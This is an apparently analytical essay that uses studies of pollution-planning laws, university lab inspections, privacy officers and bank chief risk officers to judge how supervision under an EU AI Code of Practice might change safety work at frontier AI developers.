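In the early 1990s, fourteen US states passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. The laws did not require a specific reduction or method. Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) compares plants under such laws with other plants, using data on just over 31,000 in total. The plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* cites Bennear's earlier estimate that the extra reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds.

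Planning may work because companies do not look for every improvement that would pay for itself. Searching takes time, and managers may underestimate its benefits. Once the law requires companies to search, they have good reason to adopt what they find. A frontier-risk unit describing its tests for a Model Report might similarly discover that it had not kept some logs, and fix the problem in a day.

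Delaying a release or giving up computing power would cost much more. Coglianese and Nash drew on a conference of researchers, officials and business people, many of whom thought the largest environmental improvements needed heavy investment or a different business strategy. They doubted that a planning requirement alone could bring about either. If they are right, the Code is more likely to improve a developer's procedures than to change its release dates.

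Plants reported their own releases, which is a weakness of the pollution data. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Incident reports from AI developers have the same problem. A company that reports ten model escapes may be less safe than one that reports two, or it may have searched its logs more carefully.

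Voluntary schemes have a weaker record. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up with their industry in 1998. They reduced their environmental impact compared with 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme began. It would be a mistake to credit the programme with those earlier improvements, or to credit the Code with tests that developers were already running in 2024.

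The EPA also ran Performance Track, a voluntary programme that rewarded companies for good environmental management. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Coglianese and Nash found that the EPA could never show that members had better environmental results than other companies. Members differed mainly in being more likely to value public outreach and cooperation with government. Signing the Code may likewise reveal more about the relationship a company wants with the Commission than about how safe its models are.

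### How expecting an inspection changed laboratories

In 1999 EPA inspectors spent five days at an American research university and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Both sides considered all but one minor. The one serious failure was that the university had no uniform practices across its more than 500 laboratories and no clear division of responsibility. To settle the matter, the university promised to build a safety management system that the EPA would return to check.

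From 2001 to 2007, Huising, Silbey and other researchers attended meetings, interviewed staff, worked in laboratories and traced how the university resolved more than 30 questions about compliance. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) focuses on new safety coordinators, whose job was to inspect laboratories and persuade scientists to correct problems. The coordinators had some laboratory experience but little specialised knowledge, and most of the university's safety specialists ignored them.

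The university's written rules were of little help. One item on the safety checklist was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use," but the checklist did not define appropriate storage or how long a chemical had to go unused before it counted as "not in use." The specialists had always judged such things case by case, but scientists wanted an answer they could apply, and a coordinator who could not give one lost credibility.

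One question was what scientists could pour down the sink. Many of them believed that tanks in the basement made acidic waste safe. The coordinators studied blueprints, talked to scientists and maintenance staff, and found that only some buildings had such tanks and that renovations had disconnected or removed some of them. Scientists who moved to a new building kept their old habits. The coordinators persuaded the university to put a sticker above laboratory sinks listing eleven kinds of substance that were safe to pour away.

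This changed the scientists' daily work, even though the rule was imperfect. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create more waste to collect. The coordinators preferred a cautious rule that people would follow. Huising and Silbey conclude that such work needs at least a credible threat of outside inspection, time that managers have not already filled, and freedom to investigate without close control.

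When the EPA returned in the seventh year, it declared the university compliant, although some practices still fell short. The study covered one university with unusually committed managers, and it measured success by compliance, not by accidents avoided. The university had no record of spills or leaks before the first inspection, so there was no accident rate to improve.

Anticipating scrutiny would have the same effect at an AI developer only if researchers believed the AI Office might compare a report with the logs or repeat one of their tests. The AI Office has the power to do both, but it may rarely do so because its staff is small. A unit that expects officials to read only its written argument has more reason to improve the argument than the test. Researchers would also need some idea of what weaknesses officials could find, and they may not get it if lawyers attend all the meetings.

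Regulators can sometimes check compliance without sending inspectors. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* examined the first compulsory online programme in the United States for reporting and auditing wastewater discharges. It compared changes over time with and without the programme, and found that the programme made reports more complete and reduced discharges. Software can easily check a discharge figure against a permitted limit, but an expert has to read a Model Report because it contains tests that the company designed and an argument for accepting the remaining risk.

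### Whether internal specialists gain influence

Supervision can also help people in a company who already wanted stricter practices. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that this happened in banks, where risk managers may agree with supervisors more often than business heads do. A risk manager who lost an argument about lending last year might win it this year because an examiner has raised the same concern.

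Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) and found that the officers gained influence where regulators were active and the rules were open-ended. A company can give a precise rule to a junior lawyer, but when the rule is vague and the regulator is likely to act, managers need someone who can predict what the regulator will accept. The main weakness is that the officers were describing their own importance, and the interviews did not measure whether customers had more privacy.

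The Code is open-ended, and the AI Office has begun to ask questions. Somebody at each developer will probably gain influence as a result, but it may not be the head of the frontier-risk unit. The head will gain influence only if managers need technical judgement to predict the AI Office's reaction and seek that judgement before deciding on a release. If a lawyer's advice is enough, the new compliance staff would gain the influence instead.

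The Digital Services Act does more than the Code to protect internal specialists. It requires very large online platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The head of the function reports directly to the company's management body, which must approve that person's removal. The Code mentions separating the executive who monitors risk from research and product development only as part of a suggested arrangement.

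The platform law protects compliance officers, but not the engineers who study how a platform recommends posts or videos. Copying it for AI could therefore protect a developer's compliance officer without protecting its frontier-risk researchers. The researchers would still benefit if the officer took their objections to the board.

Specialists with the same title may also do different work. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of risk teams in banks, found that some wanted to advise on important business decisions as experts, while others wanted to build risk into formal performance measures. A frontier-risk team could similarly argue its case at a release meeting or set a test score that automatically triggers a review. An automatic trigger is harder for an impatient manager to ignore, but it works only if the score measures the right thing.

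Staff also need time to use their influence. The university's coordinators had only three scheduled duties: a yearly meeting with laboratory representatives, inspections twice a year and a monthly staff meeting. So they could spend weeks finding out where the drains went. A programme manager who collects material for Model Reports, incident updates and product launches may never have a free week, and so would have little chance to discover that a test was unsuitable.

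### When documents take the place of changes

Waldman is less optimistic, arguing in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that compliance work can become paperwork that leaves a company's products unchanged. A company may then present its policies, training records and assessments as proof that it protects privacy, even though its product collects as much data as before. This is compatible with what Bamberger and Mulligan heard, because a privacy officer can gain influence over company policy without gaining much over the engineers.

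Coglianese and Nash similarly warn that companies whose managers have no real commitment or incentive to cut pollution may create management systems that achieve little. One participant at their conference suggested that such systems might not cause any improvement, because companies that care about pollution may both adopt a system and pollute less. Likewise, an AI developer could have a detailed Framework and good tests because its managers took safety seriously before the Code existed.

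Paperwork can also use up a scarce specialist's time. Another participant estimated that managers spent close to 100,000 hours a year on paperwork for a federal rule on preventing chemical accidents. A study of accidents presented at the same conference covered more than 15,000 chemical facilities. Spread over that many facilities, the paperwork would take each one less than seven hours a year, too little for most plant managers to notice.

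A Model Report must take far longer, and the few people who understand the tests do much of the work. The total added workload for the AI industry could therefore be small even if it is considerable for a frontier-risk unit.

Compliance staff may add to the burden. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by the sociologist Frank Dobbin, describes earlier research on professionals who expanded their roles by exaggerating the risk of government sanctions. A compliance officer at an AI developer could do the same and demand records that no official wants. But exaggeration could also help researchers if it persuaded managers to pay for a test they had previously refused.

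The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their systemic risks every year, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on both. This gives outsiders more to read than the Code's summaries do. However, a report can describe a risk and list measures against it without showing that the platform changed how it recommends content. An auditor may be able to confirm that the company did the assessment, but not that the assessment changed any decisions.

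In a review of research on bank supervision, Hirtle and Kovner found that investors learn something from disclosures, but that the effect is difficult to separate from changes in supervision and regulation. The platform law raises the same difficulty, since the Commission can investigate a platform while it is also publishing reports.

At an AI developer, whether a document helped would depend largely on when it was written. A frontier-risk unit that drafts its argument before it finishes testing may notice a gap while it still has time to run another test. If the unit writes the argument in the three weeks that the Code may allow after release, it can only describe the tests it has already run. It would be worse still if the researchers had to postpone work on the next model to finish the report.

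### When a risk officer made banks less careful

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to restrain corporate misconduct and excessive risk-taking. Many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) concluded that these officers encouraged the sharp rise that followed in banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset). According to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), an article by Ncontracts, which sells risk-management services, the study covered the 157 largest US banks, and those with a risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

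The sociologists offer two explanations. Many risk officers aimed to maximise profit relative to risk, and the derivatives looked attractive by that standard. The appointments may also have led to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterwards. Pernell told the University of Toronto that creating the post signalled to other managers that someone else was handling risk, so they had less reason to police themselves.

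The study's main weakness is that banks chose whether to appoint a risk officer. A bank might have appointed one because it planned to trade more derivatives, so the appointment may not have caused the increase. Data on derivatives holdings also don't show what managers were thinking, so the evidence for false reassurance is less direct than the evidence that holdings rose.

These findings do not contradict those of Hirtle and colleagues. Bank examiners answer to the Federal Reserve, whereas a risk officer answers to the bank's managers and may share their aims. According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, the Dodd-Frank Act nonetheless later required a risk officer at every publicly traded bank with at least $50 billion in assets. Those with at least $10 billion needed a board risk committee whose members understood the subject.

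False reassurance would occur at an AI developer only if people outside the frontier-risk unit became less careful because the unit exists. Suppose a product team wants to let a model send emails without a user's approval. The team knows that the unit has tested the model and sent the AI Office a report, so nobody asks whether the tests covered email. Without the unit, someone on the product team might have worried about the risk.

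A company could reduce this danger by keeping product managers responsible for the risks they create, as the Code's suggested arrangement does. This would not help much with the other problem in the banks, where the specialists themselves favoured the risky products. A head of frontier risk whose bonus depended on releasing models on time might find ways to call a model safe enough, and the AI Office would see a well-qualified person approving it.

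### How far the comparison holds

The studies had comparison groups and outcomes that researchers studying AI developers mostly lack:

| Subject | What the researchers studied | Comparison | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Banks with more than $500 million in assets, drawn from twelve districts | Similar banks in other districts | Bad loans and volatility |
| Chief risk officers | 157 large US banks | Banks without one | Holdings of risky derivatives |
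| Pollution planning | Just over 31,000 plants | Plants in states without such a law | Pounds of toxic releases |
| Laboratory safety | One university | None | Compliance at a later inspection |
| AI developers under the Act | A few companies | Perhaps Meta, which the Act also binds | No agreed measure |

The effect of supervision is hard to measure with so few companies, because a single accident can dominate the record. One unusual factory makes little difference among 31,000, but the attack on Hugging Face affected almost everything OpenAI did that summer. The small number also lets the AI Office give each company individual attention. If ten companies had models in the systemic-risk class, the 38 people who worked on AI safety in July would average nearly four per company. In the attention it gets, every leading developer may resemble a bank at the top of its district.

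The speed of AI development also has a mixed effect. A letter about one model may arrive when the frontier-risk unit is already testing the next, so criticism of a standing procedure, such as how the company isolates its tests, is more likely to be useful than criticism of one result. But conference participants cited by Coglianese and Nash expected better environmental management to bring its largest benefits only when a company designed its next product. That may take years at a factory but a few months at a leading AI developer.

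The AI Office also has much less experience than the Federal Reserve. Until the early 1990s, the Fed's supervisors mainly checked the quality of a bank's loans once a year. When they began to assess how banks managed risk, they could draw on a long history of bank failures to judge what good management looked like. The AI Office has to assess risk management from the start, with very few accidents to learn from. Its officials may therefore struggle to tell a company that its approach is wrong, and a confident frontier-risk unit may readily disagree with them.

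The most serious difference is probably that AI has no agreed measure of risk that means the same thing at every company. Large banks rarely fail, so Hirtle and colleagues used bad loans and volatile earnings as signs of risk. For AI developers, a higher score on a hacking test may reflect a more capable model, a better test or weaker safeguards. If supervision led a frontier-risk unit to test more thoroughly, the unit would probably find more dangerous abilities and report more incidents, so its company could look less safe for a while.
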